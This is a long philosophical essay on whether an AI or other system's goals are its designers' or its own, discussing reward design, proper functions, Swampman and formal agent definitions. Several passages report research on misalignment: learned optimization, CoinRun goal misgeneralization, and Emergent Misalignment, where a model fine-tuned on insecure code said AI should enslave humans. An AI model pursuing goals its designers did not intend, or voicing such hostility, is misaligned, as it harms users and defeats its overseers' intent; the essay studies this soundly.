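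An observer who had never heard of firm 2 would reach the opposite conclusion, because an owner without competitors does best by giving the manager the owner's own goal. Seeing the bonus of 3, this observer would think it 89 per cent probable that the owner wanted profit plus 3 per unit, which is actually the manager's goal and not the owner's. With the chained animal and the pebble, too, a chooser who understood the structure but not its surroundings gave the more sensible answer about the structure. The less the imagined chooser can exploit the particular situation, the more the choice seems to depend on what the system itself is like.

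The manager may want only the pay, not more sales. But Fershtman and Judd mention that an owner could get the same effect by hiring people with a known inclination, such as managers who like to advertise aggressively. A manager who enjoys running a large firm, and values each sale as much as 3 in profit, would need no bonus. That manager already had the goal, and the owner chose them because of it.

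A false belief could also explain the manager's behaviour. Somebody who wanted only profit but thought each unit cost 3 less than it does would make the same decisions. But in the original example we know what the contract says and can assume that the manager knows the costs.

### Is the manager's goal only a sub-goal?

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an AI system's goals come from the people who designed it, and that any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals that help it achieve theirs. This seems to reconcile the system's goal with the goal it was chosen for. Popa's example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. When the evidence is unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm, which makes sense because its designers want patients to seek help. Similarly, one could say that the manager's extra sales are only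 a means to the owner's profit.

This explains why the owner gave the manager that goal. But a manager who sold more only to raise profit would stop once selling more no longer raised it. Suppose firm 2 closes and the contract stays the same. The manager now produces 7.5 units, and the owner earns 33.75. A manager who wanted profit would have produced 6 units and earned the owner 36. The manager still pursues the bonus, even though the owner's reason for offering it is gone.

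Popa mainly asks who is responsible for what an AI system does, and looking at the designers makes sense for that question. But people can be responsible for giving a system a goal without having that goal themselves.

### Better rewards for limited agents

The manager's goal differs from the owner's because a competitor reacts to it. A system that works alone can also do better with a different goal, if its abilities are limited.

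Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ask whether an artificial agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, and remark that researchers seldom raise the question. They build on a definition from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Let *F* be the designer's measure of success, which gives each history a number. Let *r* be the reward function that the agent tries to maximise. The *optimal reward function* is the one that leads to the greatest success on average:

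*r*\* = the *r* with the highest expected value of *F*(*h*)

Here *h* is the history produced when the agent acts and learns with the reward function *r* in an environment drawn at random from a given set. The search for *r*\* includes the reward function that copies *F*, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than the copy and may do better.

In one experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. But the bird can see a worm only when they are in the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has already searched.

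The researchers compared several birds over 200,000 steps, averaged across 200 trials. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200 worms. A bird rewarded only for eating, as the designer's goal would suggest, ate fewer than two. Presumably it kept returning to where it had last eaten, although the next worm is always somewhere else.

The best reward function the researchers found gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not recently done in the same place. With it, the bird ate about 14,900 worms. A bird that could keep track of where it had searched ate about 23,000. So if the designer wants worms eaten but can't give the bird a better memory, it is best to reward the bird mostly for novelty.

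In a related experiment, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A novelty reward again helped, until the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. After that, no reward function did better than the designer's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without limits never gain from having a goal different from their designer's. This may be true of an agent on its own, but not of the manager, whose different goal remains useful even if the manager makes no mistakes.

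Singh and colleagues give a less extreme example. An agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counts as success, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions the researchers tried, every one that did better than the best function rewarding only eating also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be small, because an agent that cared too much about water didn't eat often enough. The agent with the best reward function wants to avoid thirst for its own sake, even though the measure of success gives no value to water.

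Taken literally, the same reward function strangely favours being fed and thirsty, which earns 1.0, over being fed and not thirsty, which earns only 0.5. The agent is so rarely in either state that Singh and colleagues leave both out when they calculate the penalty for thirst. These two rewards probably had little effect on success, so other values would have done about as well in the search. If so, choosing a reward function for its results can leave a system with preferences that serve nobody's purpose.

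### What an installed reward says about its designer

In these experiments the designer knows what counts as success, and the agent has limited abilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who makes mistakes. In its example, Alice builds a robot that should quickly reach a target, staying on dirt paths and off the grass where possible. She writes a reward function for dirt, grass and targets, but forgets about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives straight in, because its reward function doesn't penalize doing so.

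The robot could avoid this by treating its reward function as evidence of what Alice wants rather than as a definition of it. If *r* is the reward function she installed and *r*\* is the one she really wants the robot to satisfy, the likelihood is

P(*r* | *r*\*) ∝ exp(β *V*(*r*, *r*\*))

*V* is the expected total reward, as measured by *r*\*, if the robot follows *r* in the environment Alice had in mind. β measures how reliably she picks a good reward function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get the likelihood we divide by the sum over all the reward functions she could have installed. The formula is very similar to Ramachandran and Amir's for inferring a reward from behaviour, except that the action is now the designer's choice of a reward function. As before, Bayes' theorem turns the likelihood into a probability for each possible *r*\*.

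Suppose the robot can take a dirt path or a shorter route across the grass. If Alice minds grass, the dirt path is worth 3 to her and the grass route 1. If she doesn't, the dirt path is worth 2 and the grass route 3. She can install a penalty for grass, which sends the robot along the dirt path, or leave it out, which sends it across the grass. With β = 1, she installs the penalty 88 per cent of the time if she minds grass and 27 per cent of the time if she doesn't. If we first thought the two cases equally likely, finding the penalty raises the probability that she minds grass to 77 per cent.

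The absence of a penalty for lava does not change the probability that Alice minds lava. The environment she had in mind contained no lava, so a penalty would not have changed the robot's route there, and she was no more likely to include one if she hates lava than if she doesn't care about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route that would turn out best under the least favourable of the reward functions that remained plausible. In their simulated grids, the designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the robot then had to cross maps that were 5 per cent lava. Robots that reasoned about the designer entered the lava less often than robots that took their reward literally, even when they had no sensor that could identify lava. All the robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target,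 because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

One drawback of the method is that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that Alice would have liked, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes a simple pattern of mistakes, and the paper leaves experiments with human designers for later. If designers keep making the same mistake, the robot could draw the wrong conclusion, as the noisily rational observer did about the smoker.

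Inverse reward design is probably the closest thing to a working version of the chooser reading. It involves a real designer, so claims about her intentions can be right or wrong, and the formula specifies which environment she had in mind. It also has separate utility functions for what the robot pursues (*r*) and what Alice wants (*r*\*). Oesterheld's formula has only one, *u*, so it can't express a difference between the two goals.

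In principle, the formula works even for the bird, because *V* depends on how the agent actually behaves. A designer who wants worms and knows about the bird's poor memory would probably install a reward for novelty, so finding that reward is evidence that the designer wants worms. It may also be evidence that the designer wants exploration for its own sake, and we would need a prior to decide between the two.

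Separating the two goals makes each easier to state, but the designer's goal may not be written down anywhere. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, assumes that the designer knows the true reward function only implicitly. We might have to ask Alice what she thinks about lava, and she might not have thought about it before.

### Selection without a plan

Natural selection can also produce organisms whose goals differ from what it selects for, although nobody intended the goals or the selection. Selection favours genes that help organisms reproduce, but the organisms seek food, comfort, company and many other things.

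*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) collects examples from psychology. Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place rather than eat, and will even cross an electrified grid to reach one. According to an influential older theory, animals learn to like such activities because these have led to food or relief in the past. But children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. Animals also stay interested in exploring when it no longer leads to anything else they need, whereas a learned reward soon loses its appeal in that case. Singh and colleagues conclude that the interest in exploring evolved.

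An experiment with an agent that must open boxes to get food shows how a system could have a different goal from the one it was chosen for. The agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. Only eating counts as success. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions, and the best one gives a hungry agent a slightly less negative reward when a box is half open than in its usual situation. The agent therefore spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and by the time the food arrives it has learned where the boxes are and how to open them. Under the best function that rewards only eating, an agent doesn't start learning this until step 10,000.

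If we treat natural selection as the chooser, a monkey, a rat and a child all have the same goal, to leave descendants. Because they share this goal, it doesn't help us predict which of them will work on a puzzle. It helps to know what each one is interested in, even though those interests evolved because they helped its ancestors reproduce.

Singh and colleagues' agents receive their reward throughout life and keep adjusting to it, but many other AI systems stop learning after training and may then pursue something other than what the training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *base objective*, which the training process uses to score a system, from any objective that the trained system itself searches for ways to achieve. The two objectives can lead to the same behaviour in training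 and to different behaviour elsewhere.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. This behaviour fits the goal of reaching the end of the level better than the designers' goal of reaching the coin. Both goals had always led to the same reward during training, so nothing in the training favoured the one the designers intended.

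More recent systems can acquire tendencies that are much further from the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

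It is unclear whether these answers express a goal or only a way of talking. But the training examples contained only code, and someone who tried to predict the model's answers from the researchers' choice of examples would probably have failed. Dennett's imaginary robot, which sets its own goals while keeping its hibernating owner alive for centuries, raises the same possibility for a system its makers designed carefully.

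### When people make more tools

Which reading is right also matters for Oesterheld's moral theory, which adds up the welfare of all structures, each weighted by the probabilities of its utility functions. If these probabilities are about the intentions of whoever chose the structure, people could give their own preferences more weight by making more tools. Oesterheld doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from his formula.

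Suppose Alice wants a room to be warm and Bob wants it to be cool. Each counts as one structure, with a probability of 0.9 for the goal they have. Fulfilling a goal adds its probability to the total, so their preferences balance. Now Alice makes 100 draught excluders, long cushions that block cold air under a door. Someone who wanted a warm room would have good reason to choose one, so suppose each has a probability of 0.4 for that goal. The total weight of a warm room is now 0.9 + 40 = 40.9, compared with 0.9 for a cool one. Although there are still only two people in the room, Bob's preference now hardly affects the total.

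If a utility function states the system's own goal, a cushion wants nothing, and the preferences still balance. We get the large difference only if we count what somebody might have wanted the cushion for as the cushion's own preference.

The extra weight goes to whatever goal the tools serve, regardless of who made them. If Bob made the draught excluders to sell them, they would still count in favour of warmth. But people mostly make tools for their own purposes or their customers', so those who own many tools would tend to gain influence over the total. Durable tools would also count for longer, because Oesterheld adds up welfare at every time step. A stone wall that stands for 4,000 years would count for 50 times as long as a builder who lived to 80, even if nobody still wanted the wall.

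The manager would have a similar problem. If the bonus of 3 makes it 89 per cent probable that the chooser wanted profit, the owner's profit makes up most of the manager's "welfare". A change that raised profit but took away everything the manager enjoys about selling could then count as an improvement for the manager.

Oesterheld could try to avoid these results by counting each chooser's goal only once, however many tools serve it. But his choosers are imaginary, so we can't say whether 100 cushions have one chooser or 100. He could also exclude tools from the sum, but he would have to say which structures are tools and which have preferences of their own, a kind of distinction he wanted to avoid. A prior that gives almost all the weight to constant utility functions would reduce each cushion's influence, though Alice could make up for this by producing more cushions.

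The system reading doesn't entirely prevent people from multiplying their preferences. Alice could still create 100 beings that want warm rooms as much as she does, and a sum over all preferences would then favour warmth. Many people would find this troubling as well, but a cold room would at least be bad for each of those beings.

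## Does the way a system came to exist decide what its goal is?

Suppose Alice makes a draught-excluding cushion to keep a room warm, and Bob buys it and uses it to prop a window open to cool a room. On the chooser reading, the cushion's goal is the goal of whoever chose it. Alice and Bob both chose it, so this reading doesn't determine which of their goals it has.

A manufactured object can have three choosers. The designer chooses among things that could be built, the buyer among things for sale, and the user among things within reach. Each choice is evidence about the person who made it, though sometimes weak evidence. Bob's choice of a thermostat to hold the window is weak evidence of how warm he likes a room, because a brick would have worked just as well. A pebble on a beach has no chooser unless somebody picks it up.

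### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett discusses a soft-drink machine with a device designed to accept US quarters and reject other objects. The device sometimes rejects a good quarter, and it accepts some worthless metal discs, or slugs. We call these mistakes, but the device obeys the laws of physics just as well when it accepts a slug. In Dennett's view, it detects quarters, rather than quarters and slugs, only because that is what its designers, builders, owners and users want from it.

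Somebody then moves the device to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as American quarters, so an ordinary vending machine can't distinguish the two coins. People in Panama spend both, but suppose the new owner wants only quarter-balboas. American quarters now count as slugs, even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

Suppose the device accepts 1,000 objects in its first month in Panama: 950 quarter-balboas, 40 American quarters and 10 metal discs. It has made 50 mistakes if its function is now to detect quarter-balboas, but 960 if its function is still to detect American quarters. Examining the device would not show which count is right.

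Dennett's answer, which he shares with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, depends on why the device is in Panama. If the local holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise selected it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is correct the first time it accepts one, even if nobody has reset a counter that still shows ten years of American coins. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but it can get the new function as soon as somebody who could put it to work notices what it can do.

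So the designer's choice doesn't settle the function permanently, because a later owner can select the same object for something else. How much a user's choice counts is less clear. A customer with slugs picks this machine because it accepts them, and for the customer's purpose every accepted slug is a success. Few people would say that the device becomes a slug detector during that use. Dennett can exclude the customer, who has no authority over the machine, but he gives no exact rule for when using something becomes selecting it. He thinks this hardly matters for artefacts, since we have considerable freedom in how to describe them.

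Oesterheld's hypothetical chooser gives a different answer, because no event in the device's past, including the franchise holder's decision, affects the calculation. The device serves a goal about quarters and a goal about quarter-balboas equally well, and the two goals take about equally long to describe. If the chooser doesn't know where the device will end up, the two goals are about equally probable in both countries. If the chooser does know, the goal about the local coin is more probable, even if the device came to Panama by accident and nobody has yet noticed its use.

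### Proper functions

Millikan's theory explains how selection can give a thing a function without anybody intending it. In simplified form, an object has the *proper function* of doing something if it is a copy of earlier objects that did the same thing, and their doing it helps explain why the copy exists. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's proper function and the noise it makes is a side effect.

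This definition explains how something can malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because it comes from hearts that did. Something can even have a proper function that it will almost certainly never perform. For example, the function of a sperm cell is to fertilise an egg, though most never reach one.

Many artefacts also have ancestors. People still make screwdrivers because earlier screwdrivers turned screws. A new invention has no such history, but on Millikan's theory it has a *derived proper function*, which comes from its maker's intention. The first prototype of an aircraft can therefore be for flying even if it never leaves the ground.

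Philosophers disagree about whether a designer's intention is enough to give something a function. Intention explains well how a failed prototype can still be for something, while a theory that relied only on reproduction would have to say that the prototype isn't for anything. But if intention were enough, a charm meant to stop lightning would have that function, though no charm has ever stopped lightning. One could reply that the charm does have that function and fails to perform it.

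Pipe cleaners give a better reason to look beyond the designer. Their inventor meant them for tobacco pipes, but manufacturers now make many of them for children to bend into figures. These pipe cleaners exist because earlier ones were good for crafts. If only the inventor's intention determined their purpose, a child who made a giraffe out of them would be misusing them, even though the factory made them for that use.

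Dennett says that what a thing can do is often a better guide to its function than the history of its design. His examples include an old flat iron bought as a doorstop and a mainframe computer used as a boat anchor. We can understand what each object is doing without asking what its designers had in mind.

But inferring a system's purpose from its abilities can also lead to mistakes. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara et al., 2010) discusses ancient Babylonian vessels that contain iron and copper and could have produced electricity. An archaeologist who looked only for the purpose the vessels serve best might conclude that they were batteries. According to a rival explanation, the vessels held sacred scrolls, and their makers added the metals to protect the scrolls from divine terror. If so, the vessels' ability to produce electricity doesn't explain why they were made.

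The vessels are also a problem for appealing to a hypothetical chooser. A chooser who knows what works would have good reason to pick them for making electricity. To conclude that they were for the scrolls, we would have to give the chooser the Babylonians' beliefs about metals. We could learn those beliefs only by studying the people who actually made the vessels, and then the chooser would no longer be hypothetical.

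### Two kinds of design stance

Vermaas and colleagues argue that Dennett's design stance is really two different stances, and that only one of them assumes a designer with intentions.

In the *teleological design stance*, the person making the prediction assigns the purpose and functions without assuming anything about anyone else's intentions. If investigators find that a spark from an electrical switch started a gas explosion, they can say that the switch functioned as a detonator without believing that anyone designed or chose it to cause an explosion.

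In the *intentional designer stance*, the person making the prediction assumes that another rational agent assigned the functions. An engineer who says an electrical buzzer is for making a sound normally means that its designers gave it this function. Vermaas and colleagues think both stances are necessary because people use both. They cite psychological research in which people judged what artefacts were for, including artefacts made for one purpose but used for another. The designer's original intention influenced their answers, though psychologists disagree about how strongly.

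The distinction changes how much the design stance assumes. The intentional designer stance, which explains a system by what its designers wanted, assumes more than the intentional stance does, although people usually think of the design stance as a modest step between physics and the intentional stance. We can treat a chess computer as an opponent that wants to win by assuming one rational agent, the computer, but explaining its program by what its programmers wanted means assuming other rational agents, who may have had quite different goals.

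The chooser reading looks like the intentional designer stance, since it traces a purpose to somebody else's goal. Oesterheld's version fits that stance only partly, because his chooser is imaginary. In that respect his method is closer to how the investigators treat their switch, since they also assign a purpose without believing that anybody had it.

Neither design stance shows that a thing has a goal of its own. Its functions depend on the purposes of whoever makes the prediction in the teleological stance, and on the purposes of a designer in the intentional designer stance. This seems right for buzzers and switches, but it would be strange to say about a person.

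### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a person without a history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys the body of Davidson, who is standing nearby. By pure coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

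Davidson argued that he would differ from Swampman, a physical duplicate of him created by chance. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them. It also can't mean what Davidson meant by the word "house", because it never learned the word through contact with houses.

Proper functions lead to a similar result. Swampman's heart resembles Davidson's only by chance, so it isn't a copy of earlier hearts in the required sense and doesn't have the function of pumping blood. If goals depend on proper functions, Swampman has no goals when it first walks out of the swamp. On this view, it doesn't want a drink even when it goes to the kitchen and pours a glass of water, just as Davidson would have done.

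On the system reading, this is very hard to accept. Swampman's brain responds to dehydration as Davidson's did. Swampman would look for the glasses if somebody moved them, and would open a bottle if told that the tap water was unsafe. Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would predict all of this.

The historical account also implies a change that nobody could observe. After a few years in Davidson's house, many of Swampman's habits would have histories of their own. It might try several bakeries and keep going to one because the bread there was good. A defender of the historical account could say that Swampman gradually acquires goals this way. But its friends would see it shopping for bread in both the first week and the tenth year, and they would explain it the same way each time.

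Millikan has replied to cases like this that her theory is about real living things, all of which have histories, and need not fit an imaginary creature. Similarly, chemists can say that water is H₂O even though we can imagine some other clear liquid in the rivers. The reply is fair if the theory is meant to explain how goals arose in nature. It helps less in deciding what to say about arbitrary structures in a cellular automaton, many of which nobody selected.

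She also has a more practical reason for asking about origins. In a passage that Vermaas and colleagues quote, she says that if we knew an organism had acquired perfectly rational dispositions by accident, we would be foolish to expect its apparently rational behaviour to continue. That would be good advice about a cloud that had twice drifted around an obstacle, but it is less convincing about Swampman. We know that Swampman's brain is the same as Davidson's, so we have as much reason to expect sensible behaviour from it as from him. History is often our best evidence that a thing has a reliable mechanism, but we can also have evidence about the mechanism itself.

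Swampman is no problem for Oesterheld, because his formula does not depend on whether a structure came from parents or from lightning. If Swampman stood exactly where Davidson would have been standing, the formula would assign both the same goals.

Ignoring history also causes the problem with the pebble that seemed to have a goal about avalanches. On a historical account, the pebble has no function until somebody picks it up for a purpose. That is the more sensible answer about the pebble, but a historical account gives the less sensible answer about Swampman. Neither kind of chooser seems to identify what Swampman has and the pebble lacks.

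### Would it act differently if the world were different?

One difference is that Swampman would change its behaviour if its actions had different results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

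They test for adaptation with causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The graph has three variables:

- *D* is the mouse's choice to go left or right.
- *X* is the square where it ends up. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way.
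- *U* is 1 if the mouse gets some cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

The arrows run from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

Kenton and colleagues then give each of the three variables a *mechanism variable*, which describes how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness *p*, the mechanism of *U* is the cheese's usual location *q*, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse enough trials to notice the change, and records whether its decision rule changes.

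1. The experimenter changes *q* from 0.9 to 0.1. Going left now succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the mouse switches to the left. This adds an arrow from the mechanism of *U* to the mechanism of *D*.
2. The experimenter restores *q* and changes *p* to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Going left is again better, and the mouse switches. This adds an arrow from the mechanism of *X* to the mechanism of *D*.
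3. The experimenter now hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is, and changes *p* once more. The mouse has no reason to respond, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
4. Finally, the experimenter places the mouse on the left or right regardless of its choice, and changes *q*. The mouse again has no reason to respond, which shows that it adapted to the location of the cheese only because its choice made a difference.

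The arrow from the mechanism of *U* passes the last two tests, because it doesn't depend on anything further that cheese might lead to and it disappears once the mouse's choice has no effect. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow *terminal*. It shows that *D*, the variable whose decision rule adapts, is a decision, and that *U*, the variable it adapts to, is a utility. The experimenter has identified the mouse's goal without knowing it beforehand.

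This procedure provably gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents always maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. A mouse that did its best to avoid cheese would go left at first and switch to the right when the cheese moved. Its graph would have the same arrows as a cheese-seeking mouse's, so we can infer from them that cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it.

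The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system. With a good frame, the procedure avoids a problem with the method in *Agents and Devices*, which uses only a system's actual behaviour and could wrongly classify a lucky rock as an agent.

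### Could it be pursuing a goal?

Other researchers set a lower standard. They ask only whether one can describe a system as pursuing some goal without contradicting what it does.

Biehl and Virgo give one such definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a form of the standard agent-environment model in which each combination of hidden state and action has a given reward. The system is a machine with an internal state *m*. At each step it produces an output that depends on *m*, receives an input, and moves to a new internal state.

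To interpret the machine, an observer picks a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns a belief to every internal state. A belief here is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever an input takes the machine from one internal state to another, the new belief is the one that Bayes' theorem gives, starting from the old belief and taking the action and the input into account.
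- The machine's output is always the best action for its current belief. If ω(*m*) is the output in state *m* and π\* is the optimal policy, then ω(*m*) = π\*(ψ(*m*)).

The paper's example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. In the paper's interpretation, the number is the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. A state of 0 therefore means certainty that the hidden state is 2, and the machine takes action 1. In the paper's POMDP, this action makes the next hidden state equally likely to be 1 or 2. A sensor reading of 1 then has a probability of 1/5 if the hidden state is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. After that reading, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, that the hidden state is 1, and the machine's internal state does change to 0.25.

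Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. They point out that, unlike Kenton and colleagues, they don't consider how the machine came to exist. They also don't consider its real surroundings. The beliefs in an interpretation must be consistent with each other, but they may be completely wrong about the world.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) leaves out the internal states as well and describes only behaviour. It represents a system as a *transducer*, which consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that gives the transducer the system becomes after each possible pair of output and input. This recursive definition specifies how likely each output is after any sequence of past outputs and inputs.

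A *teleo-environment* represents the goal and the beliefs together. It is another transducer, which takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor readings, along with a signal for success or failure that the system doesn't receive. A system is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other system has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. An observer may then attribute the corresponding goal and beliefs to the system.

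Because only the first success counts, the goal can affect which beliefs fit the system. Suppose a system's first action succeeds nine times out of ten and takes it to environment A. When the action fails, the system ends up in environment B. It can't tell A from B, and each requires a different action to succeed. It should act as if it were in B, although it is probably in A, because in A it has already succeeded. An observer who saw only the second action might conclude that the system wrongly believed it was in B.

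McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. For example, all behaviour is equally good in a world where success is impossible. They also prove that a system is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that its past inputs and outputs determine its next output. The proof uses a world in which success becomes impossible as soon as the system deviates from its actual behaviour.

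This is close to the utility function that the Roomba's owner objected to. The authors accept that such interpretations are rarely useful. They see the large number of interpretations as a strength, because taking the intentional stance is a choice and there can be several ways of taking it. But they also say that their theory can't yet identify the better interpretations, and somebody who wants to know a system's goal would need it to do that.

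### One thermostat

Consider a thermostat whose sensor reads either cold or warm at each step. It turns the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. A factory made it to control room temperature. We can also imagine an identical object that formed by chance, as Swampman did, and happens to sit in a wall with the right wires attached.

| Account | Thermostat from the factory | Identical object formed by chance |
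|---|---|---|
| Millikan's proper functions | Has the function of controlling temperature | Has no function |
| Oesterheld's hypothetical chooser | A goal about temperature gains probability | The same |
| Kenton and colleagues | An agent only together with its creation process | Not an agent |
| Biehl and Virgo | An agent when paired with a suitable POMDP | The same |
| McGregor and colleagues | Behaves as if it had any of a large number of goals | The same |

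Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent by itself because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would turn the cooler on when the room was cold and make the room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have designed the thermostat to work the other way round. The thermostat and its creation process together therefore adapt and count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues treat the training of an AI program as part of an agent, while a trained program that no longer learns is generally not an agent by itself.

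On Biehl and Virgo's definition, the thermostat needs only two internal states, which we can interpret as certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm. Suppose each warm step adds a reward of 1, each step of heating subtracts 0.5, and a reward loses 10 per cent of its value for every step of delay. Heating a cold room warms it nine times out of ten, and a warm room without heating turns cold one time in five. Heating then adds about 1.11 to future reward when the room is cold, which is more than the 0.5 it subtracts, but only about 0.25 when the room is warm. The best policy is therefore to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so the interpretation is consistent.

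We could replace "cold" with "dry", "warm" with "moist" and "heater" with "sprinkler" throughout the description of the thermostat, and every number would stay the same. The thermostat would then count as an agent that wants moist soil and believes it is watering a garden. Biehl and Virgo's definition allows this because it doesn't require an agent's beliefs to be true. To rule out the garden interpretation, we have to consider either what the thermostat is connected to or what somebody made it for.

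We can illustrate McGregor and colleagues' account with an inspector who visits once, at a time the thermostat can't predict. The visit succeeds if the heater is on in a cold room or off in a warm one. The thermostat is optimal for this goal. Both it and a thermostat that always does the opposite are optimal for the trivial goal, which can't be achieved.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems to support the chooser reading, although their test doesn't single out the designers. An owner who noticed that the thermostat made a cold room colder could rewire or replace it. The thermostat and its owner together would therefore also adapt, even if the thermostat had formed by chance. The test requires that somebody can change the thermostat, before or after it is installed.

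If we include other people in the system, we may also find a goal that has little to do with temperature. Suppose the graph contains the heater, the temperature and the manufacturer's profit, and the designers work only for profit. If customers paid the same whether their rooms were warm or cold, the designers would have no reason to build a different thermostat for a cooler than for a heater. The procedure would then label profit as the utility and temperature as a means to it, just as the mouse's position was a means to cheese. That would correctly describe the manufacturer, but the thermostat would still respond only to the temperature.

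## Do "true intentions" exist in a purely physical world?

A thermostat responds to the temperature whether or not anyone made it to do so. It is harder to say whether anything in a physical world has a goal beyond such responses. Oesterheld thinks that in a purely physical world there is nothing but the structure itself, so his calculation can't discover its "true intentions". In his view, we only imagine that the structure has a real utility function and that Bayes' theorem helps us find it. He concludes that a structure's expected utility, the average over all the utility functions it might have, is "as actual as possible".

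A probability is usually about something that is either true or false, even if nobody knows which, such as whether the buyer of the scissors was left-handed. If no structure has a true utility function, what is the posterior P(*u* | *str*@*i*) a probability of?

### What the posterior could mean

The posterior for *u* might be the probability that something with the goal *u* chose the structure in the past. That makes sense for the scissors, and we could check the answer by finding the buyer. But nobody chose the structure 101 in the ring of six cells, so every claim about its past chooser should have a probability of zero, whereas Oesterheld's posteriors for any structure add up to 1. He could restrict the theory to structures that somebody selected, but then he would have to say which ones those are, and he wanted to avoid such a list.

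The posterior could instead be the probability that, if a chooser had existed, it would have had the goal *u*, as Oesterheld's mention of "some hypothetical entity" suggests. But if one person gives 101 a 90 per cent probability of having a certain goal and another gives it 10 per cent, nothing that happens in the ring will prove either of them wrong, because they disagree only about what kind of chooser to imagine.

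The posterior could instead be a score for how well a utility function fits a structure, adjusted for how simple the function is and how many other structures it would fit, rather than the probability of anything. Oesterheld comes close to this when he says he interprets the degree to which *u* is important to a structure as a posterior probability. A score doesn't have to match a hidden fact, so this reading suits his view that only the structure exists.

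But if the posterior is only a score, we lose the usual reason for treating it as a probability. In the example with eight structures, the observed structure's posteriors were 49.7, 12.4, 37.3 and 0.6 per cent. Squaring them and rescaling to a total of 100 gives 61.5, 3.8, 34.6 and almost zero. The order stays the same, but the structure's welfare when all its goals succeed falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Squaring is a mistake if the original numbers are the right probabilities of something, and people who bet according to the squared numbers will lose money in the long run. But if the numbers are only scores, it is hard to say why welfare should depend on one scale and not the other.

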